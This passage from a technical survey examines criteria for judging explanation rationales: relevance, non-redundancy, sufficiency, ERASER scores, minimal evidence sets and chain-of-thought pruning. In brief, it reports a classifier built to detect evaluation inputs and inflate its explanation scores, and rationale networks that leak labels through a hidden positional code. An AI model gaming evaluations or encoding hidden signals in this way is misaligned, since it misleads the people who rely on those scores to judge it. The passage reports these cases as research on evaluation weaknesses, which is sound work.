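- Smog contains ozone, and particulates are in smog, so particulates are in ozone.

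The crowdworkers accepted the argument about cells and rejected the one about smog. The two have the same graph and nearly the same wording, so no test of their form could separate them. The argument about cells is no better as a deduction, but people accept it because its conclusion is true. Human judgements of validity may therefore be an unreliable standard.

Jhamtani and Clark considered only pairs of sentences, where there is little room for drift. *Hybrid Autoregressive Inference for Scalable Multi-hop Explanation Regeneration* (2021) compared several versions of a system on explanations of different lengths. Every version did worse on longer explanations, probably because of drift.

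### Dead ends and inherited errors

Current language models write their own reasoning and rarely jump from plants to company finance because of a shared word. Their rationales fail in other ways, one of which is close to a failure of weak relevance. In *DAG-Math*, Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2025) asked models to solve competition mathematics problems and to name the earlier steps that each step depends on. They call a solution "logically closed" if every step except the final answer has at least one later step that depends on it.

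Requiring every step except the answer to have an outgoing arrow is equivalent to corrected weak relevance when the graph has no cycles. Suppose every step except the answer has an outgoing arrow, and follow arrows from any step. Without cycles we never revisit a step, and there are finitely many steps, so we must eventually stop at the answer. Conversely, any other step with a path to the answer must have an outgoing arrow. With cycles the equivalence can fail, because two steps that point only to each other both have outgoing arrows but no path to the answer.

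Zhang and colleagues tested two Gemini models on problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. They measured how often the models gave the right answer and how often the solution was also closed. Each model ran with and without "thinking", a longer stretch of reasoning before it presents its solution.

| Model | Thinking | Correct answer | Correct and closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 52.4% | 17.0% |
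| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 64.0% | 35.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | No | 37.4% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Yes | 49.2% | 24.5% |

Even with thinking enabled, about 44% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's correct solutions contained at least one step that did not contribute to the answer, such as an abandoned attempt or part of a second method mixed in with the first. One model asserted that an equation always has two solutions, then found that only one was possible and continued from there. The models date from 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a correct answer does not guarantee a weakly relevant rationale.

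Zhang and colleagues interpret the gap as a difference between searching for an answer and reasoning to it. That may be too strong, because a single step that doesn't lead to the answer fails the whole solution, which makes the test harder for long solutions. If each step independently had a 98% chance of leading to the answer, only 55% of 30-step solutions would be closed. Gemini 2.5 Flash's correct solutions averaged 30 steps, and those that were also closed averaged 23, though easier problems could also explain this difference. The graded score, which gives the share of steps that reach the answer, is fairer to long rationales.

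The opposite problem is a faulty step that does lead to the answer. Any path that makes a statement relevant can also carry its errors into later steps. Mukherjee and colleagues call a step an accumulation error if its own reasoning is valid but at least one of its premises is wrong. GPT-4o detected 13% of these errors in school mathematics solutions that had ended in a wrong answer when it checked each step given the whole preceding solution. It detected 45% when it first identified each step's premises and then checked the step against those alone. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 12% and 58%.

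Once the links are known, the model looks for steps that are wrong in themselves, and a program then follows the links from each one to find the steps that depend on it. With this method, both models became slightly more likely to reject correct steps. The reference labels came mostly from another model, OpenAI's o1-preview. When two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand, they disagreed with its error labels in five.

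One reason to draw the intermediate steps, even where strong relevance would penalise them, is that they show which statements an error affects. If a rationale for the causeway claim gives the wrong time for high tide, a reader of the tree can see that the statement about flooding loses its support but the statement about other routes does not.

### Strongly and weakly relevant features

In machine learning, "strongly relevant" and "weakly relevant" also have an older meaning, which comes from John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*. It concerns features, the measured inputs from which a classifier predicts a label, such as a patient's age and temperature. For a feature X and a label Y:

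```
X is strongly relevant   when   P(Y | X, all other features)
                                ≠ P(Y | all other features)
                                for some values of the features

X is weakly relevant     when   X is not strongly relevant, but
                                P(Y | X, S) ≠ P(Y | S)
                                for some set S of other features
                                and some values
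```

A strongly relevant feature carries information about the label that no combination of the other features provides. A weakly relevant feature adds information only when certain other features are missing.

John and colleagues illustrate this with five features that are each 0 or 1. The label is 1 when exactly one of X1 and X2 is 1. X4 is always the opposite of X2, and X5 is always the opposite of X3. X1 is strongly relevant because no other feature can replace it. X2 and X4 are weakly relevant because a classifier needs one of them but not both. X3 and X5 are irrelevant. The example also shows an extreme form of joint support, since the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1 given either X1 or X2 alone, but the two together determine it.

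A feature cannot be both strongly and weakly relevant, but an explanation that is strongly relevant in Kotonya and Toni's corrected sense is always weakly relevant too. The relevance of a feature is a statistical property of a whole dataset, while the relevance of an explanation in their sense depends on the arrows in a single rationale.

The most misleading difference is that "strong" means indispensable for features but directly linked for explanations. Suppose a rationale cites two independent tide tables that both give high tide as 12:10, and each has an arrow directly to the verdict that high tide was at that time. The rationale is strongly relevant, yet either table could be removed without any loss to the justification.

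## Non-redundancy and minimal explanations

A second tide table that only repeats the first is the sort of surplus that a test for redundancy ought to catch. Kotonya and Toni state such a test in their Definition 9, which takes propositions out of an explanation one at a time:

```
(P, R) is non-redundant   when, for every p in P other than ŷ,
                          (P', R') is not a deductive explanation for ŷ

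P' = P without p
R' = R ∩ (P' × P)
```

R' contains the links that remain after the removal. The printed formula keeps links that lead into the deleted proposition, although according to the accompanying text these are also removed. It should read R ∩ (P' × P'), but the error is harmless.

The phrase "not a deductive explanation" is more problematic. Kotonya and Toni add that, in practice, (P', R') fails to be a deductive explanation only if P' lacks the prediction or contains no element of the input. This is the loose condition from Definition 2, which doesn't require the propositions to justify anything.

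### Almost every explanation fails

Suppose the prediction is not itself part of the input.

1. Definition 9 never removes ŷ, so P' always contains it.
2. Removing a proposition therefore ruins the explanation only if nothing from the input is left.
3. Every explanation contains some proposition x from the input. If it also contains another proposition q besides ŷ, remove q. Both x and ŷ are still there, so q was redundant.
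4. A non-redundant explanation can therefore contain only x and ŷ. Such an explanation does pass, because removing x leaves nothing from the input.

So any explanation with two or more reasons fails, including every multi-step chain. "There is a Facebook post about Alan Turing. Mostly True." passes.

The result is even stranger when the prediction is part of the input. In the daffodil chain, the claim p3 stands in for ŷ and is part of the input. If we remove p1 and p2, p3 meets both conditions by itself. Definition 9 accepts only the daffodil claim itself, without any reasons, as an explanation of that claim.

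### Requiring sufficiency

Kotonya and Toni describe their aim better when they introduce the score for this criterion. If someone omits a proposition, they write, the explanation should no longer be "a sufficient justification for the model's prediction". We can put this into the definition by saying what "sufficient" means. In the logical sense:

```
Q = the propositions in P other than ŷ

Q is sufficient           when   Q entails ŷ

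(P, R) is non-redundant   when   Q is sufficient, and
                                 for every p in Q, Q without p is not
```

Q leaves out ŷ because every statement entails itself, so including ŷ would make all the other reasons redundant. Q must also be sufficient before any reason is removed. Otherwise "daffodils are yellow" would count as a non-redundant explanation of how long daffodils live, since removing it leaves an insufficient explanation.

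As printed, the two daffodil premises do not quite entail the claim. If we change p2 to "perennials can live for more than two years", the claim follows from the two premises together but from neither alone, so the explanation passes. Adding "daffodils are yellow" correctly makes it fail, because the claim follows without that premise.

The causeway rationale shows that the corrected definition still has a fault. The rationale's premises are the time of high tide (a), the hours of flooding (b) and the lack of another route (c). Its intermediate conclusion is that the causeway was under water at noon (d), and its final claim is that nobody could walk to the island. But a, b and c entail the claim without d, and c and d entail it without a or b, so only c is indispensable. Every rationale that spells out an intermediate conclusion has this problem, because the premises already entail that conclusion.

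The test should therefore cover only the starting premises, meaning the propositions with no incoming arrows. In the causeway example these are a, b and c, and all three are necessary. Weak relevance, which requires a path from d to the claim, tests whether d contributes. The non-redundancy test works only if the arrows are correct. In the printed daffodil chain, an arrow runs from p1 to p2, so p1 is the only starting premise, and it is not sufficient. The redrawn version, with an arrow from each premise to the claim, passes.

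Sufficiency also has a model sense, in which Q is sufficient if the model returns the same verdict when it receives the claim with Q as the only evidence:

```
m(claim, Q) = ŷ
```

Information can easily be redundant in one sense but not the other. A language model that learned about daffodils in training will probably return "Verified" with no evidence, which makes both premises redundant in the model sense. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives an example of the opposite, in which one sentence describes a man who sits on a couch and the other says he is "laying down" on it. The annotator highlighted "sits" and "laying", which is enough for a person to see the contradiction. A classifier that received only those words lost almost all its confidence in its original answer, and the rationale scored 0.002 for sufficiency on a scale where 1 is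 best.

### The printed redundancy score

Kotonya and Toni's score for redundancy involves no removal:

```
RED(E) = 1 − (1/N) × Σ [p is in X] × [p is in G]

summed over the propositions p in P
```

The links form a graph G, which should be connected. Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the best score is 0.

Suppose someone copies ten sentences from the harbour office's web page and links each to the next because they share a subject. One sentence says that nobody could walk to the island between 10:10 and 14:10 on Saturday, which settles the claim. The other nine are about moorings and prizes. All ten come from the input and are connected, so RED = 1 − 10/10 = 0, a perfect score, even though nine of them are not needed to settle the claim.

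The explanation that a race track is not usually in someone's yard gives only one reason. The contradiction depends on that reason, but neither input sentence contains it, so RED = 1 − 0/1 = 1, the worst possible score.

These calculations leave the verdict out of N. If N includes a verdict that isn't in the input, no explanation can score 0, and the ten copied sentences score 1/11. Either way, RED measures how much of a rationale comes from outside the input or is unconnected to the rest, which may be worth knowing but isn't redundancy.

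### Minimal and smallest explanations

Suppose the claim is that a museum was closed on Tuesday, and the rationale has three premises:

- r: the museum was closed all week for repairs.
- s: the museum closes on public holidays.
- t: Tuesday was a public holiday.

Both {r} and {s, t} are minimal, since each is sufficient and no smaller part of it is. Only {r} is the smallest. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) calls minimal explanations subset-minimal and smallest ones cardinally minimal. Every smallest explanation is also minimal, but the reverse is not always true. The corrected definition requires only a minimal explanation, which seems right, because a reader may have good reason to prefer the public holiday to the repairs.

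The full rationale {r, s, t} fails the test because any one of its premises can be removed. The premises s and t are sufficient together, and r is sufficient alone. An editor who deleted every redundant premise at once would have nothing left, so the editor should delete one premise and then test again. The result depends on which premise is deleted first. Deleting r leaves {s, t}, while deleting t leaves s with nothing to contribute, so s is deleted next and only {r} remains.

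It is more informative to sort the premises by the minimal sets they belong to:

- Indispensable: in every minimal sufficient set.
- Replaceable: in some but not all of them.
- Idle: in none.

This is close to the division of features into strongly relevant, weakly relevant and irrelevant. All three museum premises are replaceable, and so are two tide tables that agree. "The museum has a café" would be an idle premise. The share of idle premises is a better score than RED. It is 0 for the three museum premises, 1/4 if we add the one about the café, and 9/10 for the sentences from the harbour office.

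QuickXplain, the algorithm that finds minimal conflicts, can also find minimal explanations. Q entails ŷ exactly when Q and "not ŷ" can't be true together, so we can hold "not ŷ" fixed and search Q for a minimal set of premises that conflicts with it, which is a minimal sufficient set for ŷ. The premises have to be coherent first, because contradictory premises entail every verdict. To find the idle premises we need all the minimal sets, but six premises have only 63 non-empty subsets, so a program can test every one.

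Research on logic-based explanation asks the same question about a classifier's input features. A sufficient reason for the prediction f(x) is a set of features S that fixes the prediction whatever the other features are:

```
f(z) = f(x)   for every input z that agrees with x on the features in S
```

Real classifiers have far more features than a rationale has premises, so trying every subset is impossible. Bassan and colleagues cite a proof that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a decision tree, a simple classifier that applies a series of tests to its input. Unless P = NP, no method can always find the smallest reason in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Finding a minimal reason for a decision tree, however, is feasible.

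*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) proves that, for neural networks, the difficulty of finding the smallest reason also depends on whether the features outside S take fixed baseline values, vary freely within some range, or take random values. An evaluator who removes a sentence from a model's input must similarly choose whether to delete it or replace it with something else.

### Sufficiency lost and regained

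If some premises entail a verdict, adding more can't undo that. Evidence that falls short of proof behaves differently. Suppose the claim is that a train left at 9:00, and the rationale says:

- e: according to the station log, the train left at 9:00.
- f: the station clock is ten minutes fast.
- g: the stationmaster writes down a time ten minutes earlier than the clock shows.

| Statements | Departure time they suggest | Sufficient for the claim? |
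|---|---|---|
| e | 9:00 | Yes |
| e, f | 8:50 | No |
| e, g | 9:10 | No |
| f, g | None | No |
| e, f, g | 9:00 | Yes |

The full rationale passes the corrected definition because removing any one statement leaves it insufficient. But e is sufficient alone. Removing one statement at a time finds a minimal set only if a sufficient set stays sufficient when more statements are added. When it might not, the evaluator has to try removing groups of statements.

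Classifiers have the same problem if we only require the prediction to be probable. Bassan and colleagues define a version in which S is sufficient if the prediction stays the same with a probability of at least δ when the other features take random values. Take a classifier with two features that returns 1 if z1 = 1 or z2 = 0, and the input (1, 1):

```
Nothing fixed:    3 of 4 equally likely inputs give 1    0.75
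z2 = 1 fixed:     1 of 2                                 0.50
z1 = 1 fixed:     2 of 2                                 1.00
```

If δ is 0.7, the empty set is sufficient but {z2} is not. Bassan and colleagues prove that removing features one at a time doesn't always reach a minimal set when the explanation is for a single prediction. It always reaches one when the explanation is for a classifier's behaviour averaged over all its inputs, because fixing more features never lowers the average.

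### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness in ERASER

The most widely known measurements of this kind come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people highlighted the parts of a text that support its label. If m(x) is the probability that the model gives to its predicted label on the full text x, and r is the highlighted part, then

```
sufficiency        = m(x) − m(r)              lower is better
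comprehensiveness  = m(x) − m(x without r)    higher is better
```

Suppose a model is 90% confident in "refuted" given the full text, 85% given only the highlighted words, and 30% given only the rest. Sufficiency is 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.60, both good scores.

DeYoung and colleagues used the measures to compare ways of choosing which words to highlight. The figures below are for a classifier trained on FEVER, averaged over highlights of different lengths. Attention and gradients are quantities from inside the network, while LIME repeatedly alters the text and measures how the prediction changes.

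| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Gradients | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| LIME | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Random words | 0.034 | 0.122 |

Words with high attention scored hardly any better than random words on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Neither measure penalises a rationale for including too much text. If the rationale is the whole text, sufficiency is a perfect 0, and comprehensiveness compares the model's prediction on the full text with its prediction on an empty one.

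A concise rationale can score poorly on comprehensiveness. Carton and colleagues describe a comment that contains two personal attacks, of which the annotator highlighted one. On their versions of the measures, where higher is better, the rationale scored 1.0 for sufficiency but 0.001 for comprehensiveness, because with the highlighted attack removed, the other was enough for the classifier to keep its answer. Highlighting both would have raised comprehensiveness but made the rationale redundant. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether a rationale should include all the evidence or only enough to support the answer.

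The scores are also easy to manipulate. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, added a detector to a classifier of film reviews. The classifier worked normally on complete reviews, but when the detector recognised highlighted words alone, or a review with those words missing, it set the confidence to whatever would improve the score. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention and from 0.01 to 0.65 for random words, with no change to the classifier's accuracy. The scores can also mislead without deliberate manipulation. A text with pieces missing is unlike anything the model saw in training, so a fall in confidence may be a reaction to the gaps.

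### A word that gives away the label

A rationale can be short, sufficient in the model sense and impossible to shorten, and still explain nothing. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, studied systems in which one network selects words from a text and another predicts the label from the selection. The two train together and succeed if the label is right. Yu, Chang and colleagues point out that they can develop a code:

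```
label 0:   select the first word of the text
label 1:   select the last word of the text
```

The selecting network computes the label from the whole text and encodes it in the position of the word it selects. The predicting network needs only that position to predict the label. One word is therefore sufficient, and removing it loses the label, so the rationale is also non-redundant.

This can happen in practice. One review called a beer cloudy and said it looked "pretty gross, actually, like swamp water". A system of this kind, whose selecting network predicted the label before choosing any words, selected a full stop, "looks" and two instances of "no".

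Penalising length encourages such codes. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that a jointly trained pair with a length penalty does best by selecting at most one feature, if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels.

Yu, Chang and colleagues address this by requiring comprehensiveness. A third network is trained to predict the label from the words left over, and the selecting network is penalized when that prediction succeeds. On reviews of how a beer looks, the version without the third network predicted the label with 87.0% accuracy from the selected words, but a separate predictor reached 85.8% from the rest. With the third network, accuracy fell slightly to 85.3% from the selected words and much further, to 73.6%, from the rest, so the selection had captured more of the real evidence.

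Logical sufficiency excludes these codes without such training, because a full stop doesn't entail that a beer looks bad. Relying on the model sense of sufficiency alone is dangerous, because a written rationale that merely restates the label also meets it.

### Redundancy in explanations that people write

Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, came close to applying the corrected definition to real explanations. They sampled 100 explanations from each of three datasets, WorldTree, QASC and e-SNLI. QASC's explanations of science answers each combine two facts. Researchers translated the explanations into formal logic, then judged whether the premises entailed the answer and whether all of them were necessary. The table gives percentages.

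| Judgement | WorldTree | QASC | e-SNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and non-redundant | 12.24 | 17.65 | 31.37 | 20.42 |
| Valid, with redundant premises | 26.53 | 7.84 | 31.37 | 21.91 |
| Invalid: a plausible premise is missing | 38.78 | 21.57 | 17.65 | 26.00 |
| Invalid: logical error | 6.12 | 17.65 | 9.80 | 11.19 |
| Invalid: no discernible argument | 16.33 | 35.29 | 9.80 | 20.47 |

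On average, only about a fifth of the explanations were both valid and non-redundant, and 57.66% were invalid. The exact figures are uncertain, because two annotators judging the same explanations chose the same category 70% to 75% of the time. The percentages also match whole-number counts out of 49, 51 and 51, not 100, so they seem to cover only about half of each sample.

Much of the redundancy in e-SNLI comes from the task. In one example, the statement that four people are bandaging a head wound already entails that people are bandaging an injured head, so no explanation can add a necessary premise. The annotator wrote that "people are bandaging an injured head wound", which adds nothing the inference needs.

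The most common fault was a missing premise that readers would readily supply. It would be pedantic to reject all these explanations, and an evaluator can avoid doing so by allowing some background knowledge B:

```
Q is sufficient, given B   when   B and Q together entail ŷ
```

Redundancy then also depends on B. The second daffodil premise is redundant only for a reader who already knows that perennials can live for years. An evaluator therefore has to say who the rationale is for before calling any part of it redundant.

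Carton and colleagues studied redundancy, in the model sense, among words that people had highlighted. They removed the highlighting from random shares of these words and measured how quickly sufficiency and comprehensiveness fell for RoBERTa. If several words are each enough to predict the answer, sufficiency should fall slowly, because the words still highlighted are enough. Comprehensiveness should fall quickly, because returning any one of those words to the rest of the text lets the model predict the answer from that text. If the words are enough only in combination, sufficiency should fall quickly and comprehensiveness slowly.

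They found redundancy in two sets of film reviews and in the comments with personal attacks, which makes sense because a hostile review usually contains many hostile words. In e-SNLI and MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, the highlighted words depended more on each other. The result for FEVER is unclear. Both scores fell quickly, which should indicate brevity by their own key, but they interpret it in the text as irrelevance.

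### Finding minimal sets of evidence

In fact verification, the same problem arises before anyone writes a rationale, when a system chooses evidence from a long list. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification*, look for the smallest group of sentences that fully supports a claim. They use the language model PaLM-2L to judge whether each sentence supports the claim fully, partly or not at all, then combine the partly supporting sentences into larger groups until one gives full support.

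The chosen group of sentences exactly matched one that people had picked for 64% of claims from WiCE, a Wikipedia dataset, and 59% from SciFact, a biomedical one. When PaLM-2L had to name the group in a single step, the rates fell to 46% and 24%, mostly because it included too many sentences. PaLM-2L is a 2023 model, and a current one would probably do better when asked directly.

The method can miss premises that support a claim only in combination, because it discards any sentence that gives no support on its own. "The causeway floods for two hours either side of high tide" doesn't mention Saturday, so a judge might well rate it as no support for a claim about Saturday at noon.

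Minimal sets tend to be small. For *MiniVer-V* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in short videos, annotators chose minimal evidence for 195 claims, each with about 28 pieces available. The claims needed 3.7 pieces on average, and 72% needed four or fewer.

The annotators used the most evidence, 4.6 pieces, when the verdict was that the evidence was insufficient. Under the corrected definition they should have used none. "Insufficient" is already the right verdict for a claim with no evidence, so the empty set justifies it and everything else is redundant. Carton and colleagues found a similar effect in the classifier of personal attacks. It predicted "no attack" for an empty text, so an empty rationale for a harmless comment scored 0.971 for sufficiency. They correct for this by comparing each score with the score for an empty input. For a verdict of "insufficient", it is better to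 require the rationale to show that the available evidence, taken as a whole, leaves the question open. To judge that, a reader needs to know what the evidence was.

### Removing unneeded reasoning steps

Long chains of thought are slow and expensive, so many researchers now try to shorten them. They nearly always use sufficiency in the model sense, counting a step as unnecessary if the model still reaches the answer without it.

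Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, test each step of a successful solution in turn. They replace the step, let a model write the rest of the solution again several times, and have another model check the results. The score for the step is the share of these new solutions that fail, and steps with low scores go. The results for Qwen-2.5-72B were:

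| Problems | Steps before | Steps after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-8k (school mathematics) | 8.1 | 2.0 | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.7 | 3.0 | 69.7% | 74.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 9.2 | 5.1 | 82.6% | 87.4% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 12.5 | 12.3 | 16.7% | 23.3% |

Three quarters of the steps in the school problems were unnecessary, but hardly any of the steps in the competition problems were. The procedure uses the correct answers, so the gains in accuracy may not carry over to new questions. It also removes replaceable steps along with those that contribute nothing, because a step gets a low score whenever the model can reach the answer another way.

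*Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025) chooses which steps to remove by entropy, a measure of how unsure the model was about each word as it wrote. Accuracy did not change when a skip marker replaced the 80% of steps with the lowest entropy. These steps were mostly short and made up only about 40% of the text. Removing high-entropy steps reduced accuracy immediately.

Several studies continue this work. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) cuts each chain at the point where it is sufficient, then sorts the remaining steps into removable and non-removable. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) compresses the wording within steps. In *ChainPrune* (2026), models that learned from the shortest of several solutions to each problem wrote shorter solutions than models that learned from the longest, averaging 2,170 tokens on MATH-500 against 2,427, and were at least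 as accurate.

A reader may need a longer chain than the model does. A model can multiply two numbers without writing down the working, but someone checking the answer may need to see it. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) defines the "minimal core" of a chain as a smallest set of steps that preserves the prediction. According to the paper, the restatements and checks outside the core can still make the text easier to read.

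### Redundancy that helps readers

Li and colleagues report that annotators selecting evidence tend to include extra sentences for context, even though this breaks the requirement of minimality. A sentence that identifies the harbour office or explains what a causeway is may be unnecessary as a premise but still help a reader understand the other sentences.

Independent reasons also protect a verdict against mistakes. If two tide tables each have an independent 10% chance of a misprint, a rationale that cites one table loses its support 10% of the time. A rationale that cites both loses all its support only 1% of the time, and a reader who finds that the tables disagree knows that at least one is wrong. Similarly, the entry in the station log is enough for most readers, but someone who has heard that the clock is fast will doubt the verdict unless the rationale explains the stationmaster's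 correction.

By contrast, Li and colleagues argue that redundant evidence makes the reasoning harder to follow and confuses the people who check it. Their experiment tested a language model instead of readers. PaLM-2L reconstructed the claims almost as well from the smallest groups of evidence that people had chosen, which averaged 37 words, as from all the annotators' evidence combined, which averaged 72. So the shorter version kept nearly all the information, but the experiment can't show whether anyone found it clearer. The annotators' habit of adding context is also only indirect evidence, since they may have been wrong about what readers need.

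An evaluator can allow for both views by penalizing some kinds of surplus more readily than others. Repetition and idle premises should count against a rationale unless they help explain something else in it. Replaceable premises should count against it only when space is short. A rationale for a disputed claim is usually better with two independent reasons than with one.

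## Applying the criteria together to one text

Most of the examples so far came with their propositions and links already in place. A real rationale is ordinary prose, so an evaluator has to split it up and draw the graph before applying any of the criteria. Suppose the claim is that a town's new footbridge cost more than the council had budgeted, the verdict is "supported", and the rationale reads:

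> In March 2023 the council set aside £2 million for the footbridge. The final accounts, which an outside auditor approved, put the cost at £2.6 million. The bridge therefore cost £600,000 more than the council had set aside. So it did go over budget.

The simplest split makes each sentence one proposition:

- p1: in March 2023 the council set aside £2 million for the footbridge.
- p2: the final accounts, which an outside auditor approved, put the cost at £2.6 million.
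- p3: the bridge cost £600,000 more than the council had set aside.
- ŷ: the bridge cost more than the council had budgeted.

The words "therefore" and "so" show where the links go:

```
p1 & p2 -> p3
p3 -> ŷ
```

Strictly, p2 only reports what the accounts say. The step to p3 also needs some background knowledge, namely that accounts are accurate if an outside auditor has approved them. With that allowed, the corrected criteria give these results:

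| Criterion | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Pass | All four statements can be true together |
| Non-circularity | Pass | No path of arrows returns to its start |
| Strong relevance | Fail (1/3) | Only p3 has an arrow to ŷ |
| Weak relevance | Pass (3/3) | p1 and p2 reach ŷ through p3 |
| Non-redundancy | Pass | The starting premises, p1 and p2, are enough together, but neither is enough alone |

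This is a good rationale. Like the causeway chain, it fails strong relevance only because it states its middle step.

### The same text with a different graph

The first two sentences each contain more than one piece of information, so another evaluator might split them further:

- p1a: the council set aside £2 million for the footbridge.
- p1b: the council set the money aside in March 2023.
- p2a: the final accounts put the cost at £2.6 million.
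- p2b: an outside auditor approved the final accounts.

If each piece keeps its sentence's arrow to p3, only the verdict on non-redundancy changes. But the arrow from p2b is doubtful, because the rationale doesn't present the auditor's approval as a reason for anything, and the clause might only describe the accounts. An evaluator who leaves out that arrow gets the results in the last column.

| Criterion | One proposition per sentence | Finer split | Finer split, no arrow from p2b |
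|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Non-circularity | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Strong relevance | Fail (1/3) | Fail (1/5) | Fail (1/5) |
| Weak relevance | Pass (3/3) | Pass (5/5) | Fail (4/5) |
| Non-redundancy | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The finer split fails non-redundancy because it makes the date a separate proposition, and showing that the bridge went over budget doesn't require knowing that the council acted in March. The coarser split put the date and the budget in one proposition, so the evaluator couldn't remove one without the other.

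Without its arrow, p2b has no path to the verdict, so weak relevance fails too. But p2b is necessary, because the background knowledge covers only accounts that an auditor has approved. The failure therefore comes from the missing arrow, not from an irrelevant statement. For a reader who trusts all council accounts, p2b would be redundant.

The verdicts on the other criteria can also change while the text stays the same. A careless split could turn "set aside £2 million for the footbridge" into "the footbridge cost £2 million", which contradicts the accounts. An arrow from ŷ back to p3 would create a circle, and direct arrows from p1 and p2 to ŷ would satisfy strong relevance.

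The main practical weakness of the criteria is that they apply to a graph that a person or a model first has to extract from the text, and how they extract it can determine the result. Settling the conventions in advance, as Kotonya and Toni ask, stops an evaluator from choosing the split of the text that gives the best score, but evaluators with different conventions will still disagree. Anyone who reports a score should also publish the propositions and arrows in the graph it is based on.

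### How stable is the splitting?

Most of the evidence on splitting comes from research on checking long texts written by language models. One common measure, FActScore, splits a text into small statements and calculates the share that a trusted source supports. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) split the same biographies in six ways. The biographies were written by 12 language models about 500 people. Depending on the method, the average number of statements per biography that the original sentences supported ranged from 20.0 to 42.3, and FActScore also changed.

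The coarsest and finest methods both produced few unsupported statements, 0.2 and 1.2 per biography respectively. They differed in where they stopped splitting, and even the finest didn't divide a date into day, month and year.

Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, argue that text can be split too finely, into facts that are "too atomic". The statement that a woman won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986 could be counted as one fact or three. Once a fact stands alone, a checker may also match it to evidence about someone else with the same name. They recommend adding just enough context to identify who or what the fact is about. Adding too much context makes errors harder to locate, because one unsupported detail can make the whole statement count as unsupported. In their experiment, this affected about 6% of claims on average.

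*The Warrant Gap* (2026) finds that the way a claim is split can greatly affect the accuracy of fact-checking. Compared with asking a model about the whole claim, forcing every claim into six slots (who, what, when, where, why and how) lowered accuracy by up to 27.6 percentage points. Splitting each claim into as many facts as it contained lowered accuracy by at most 7.4 points.

For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 statements a model had extracted. Only one misreported its source, and 13 needed surrounding context to make sense. In *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* (2026), annotators reached 92% agreement on how to split statements from health videos. People and models can evidently split texts consistently if they share a convention, but several conventions are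 reasonable, and they can lead to different verdicts.

When a model splits a text into separate statements, errors are also more common among those that seem to contradict something, which are the ones an evaluator most wants to examine. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o split Wikipedia passages into 89,300 facts, then selected 1,880 that seemed likely to contradict something else in the encyclopedia. Only 955 remained after annotators checked whether the facts faithfully reflected their source paragraphs. This error rate can't be applied to all of GPT-4o's facts, because a misreported fact is more likely to clash with other text and so be selected. Someone testing a rationale for coherence should therefore compare any apparent contradiction with the original sentences.

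### Can readers recover the links?

Links are harder to extract than propositions. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, tested one kind, the link between a piece of evidence and the sentence that relies on it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small LLaMA 2 model explain the verdicts on 100 political claims and cite numbered pieces of evidence. The test has four steps:

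1. Choose a piece of evidence and delete its citation marks from the explanation.
2. Show an annotator the claim, the verdict, all the evidence and the altered explanation.
3. Ask which sentences, if any, should cite the chosen piece.
4. Compare the answer with the sentences that originally cited it.

Five annotators judged each claim. The score is F1, which is 1 when the two sets of sentences match exactly. GPT-4's explanations scored highest, at 0.74 when GPT-4 had chosen the evidence and 0.63 when people had. LLaMA 2's explanations scored 0.49 in both cases.

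A low score may mean that the model cited the wrong evidence, that the sentence is too vague to connect with any evidence, or that the annotator made a mistake. In all three cases, an evaluator who draws a graph from the wording will get a different result from one who uses the model's own citations.

Xing and colleagues also tested language models and NLI models on the task. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, GPT-4's agreement with the human annotators was 0.65, compared with 0.34 and 0.29 for the two NLI models. The NLI models received each sentence without the rest of the explanation, which probably explains much of the gap.

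The results depended heavily on which model did the testing. Xing and colleagues counted an explanation as fully attributed if the testing model could recover every citation with an F1 of at least 0.6. They used three models to test the same explanations, which GPT-4 had written from evidence chosen by people. The share that counted as fully attributed was 31% with GPT-4, 66% with GPT-3.5, and 19% with Mistral, a smaller model. All these models are a few years old, and current ones would probably do better.

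Two runs of the same model can give different results. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) used a model to extract the legal issues from 50 court judgments, along with the citations for each issue. The table shows how closely two runs of the model agreed, compared with two human experts.

| Extracted item | Two runs of the model (F1) | Two experts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal issues | 78.3% | 88.1% |
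| Citations for each issue | 73.2% | 97.1% |

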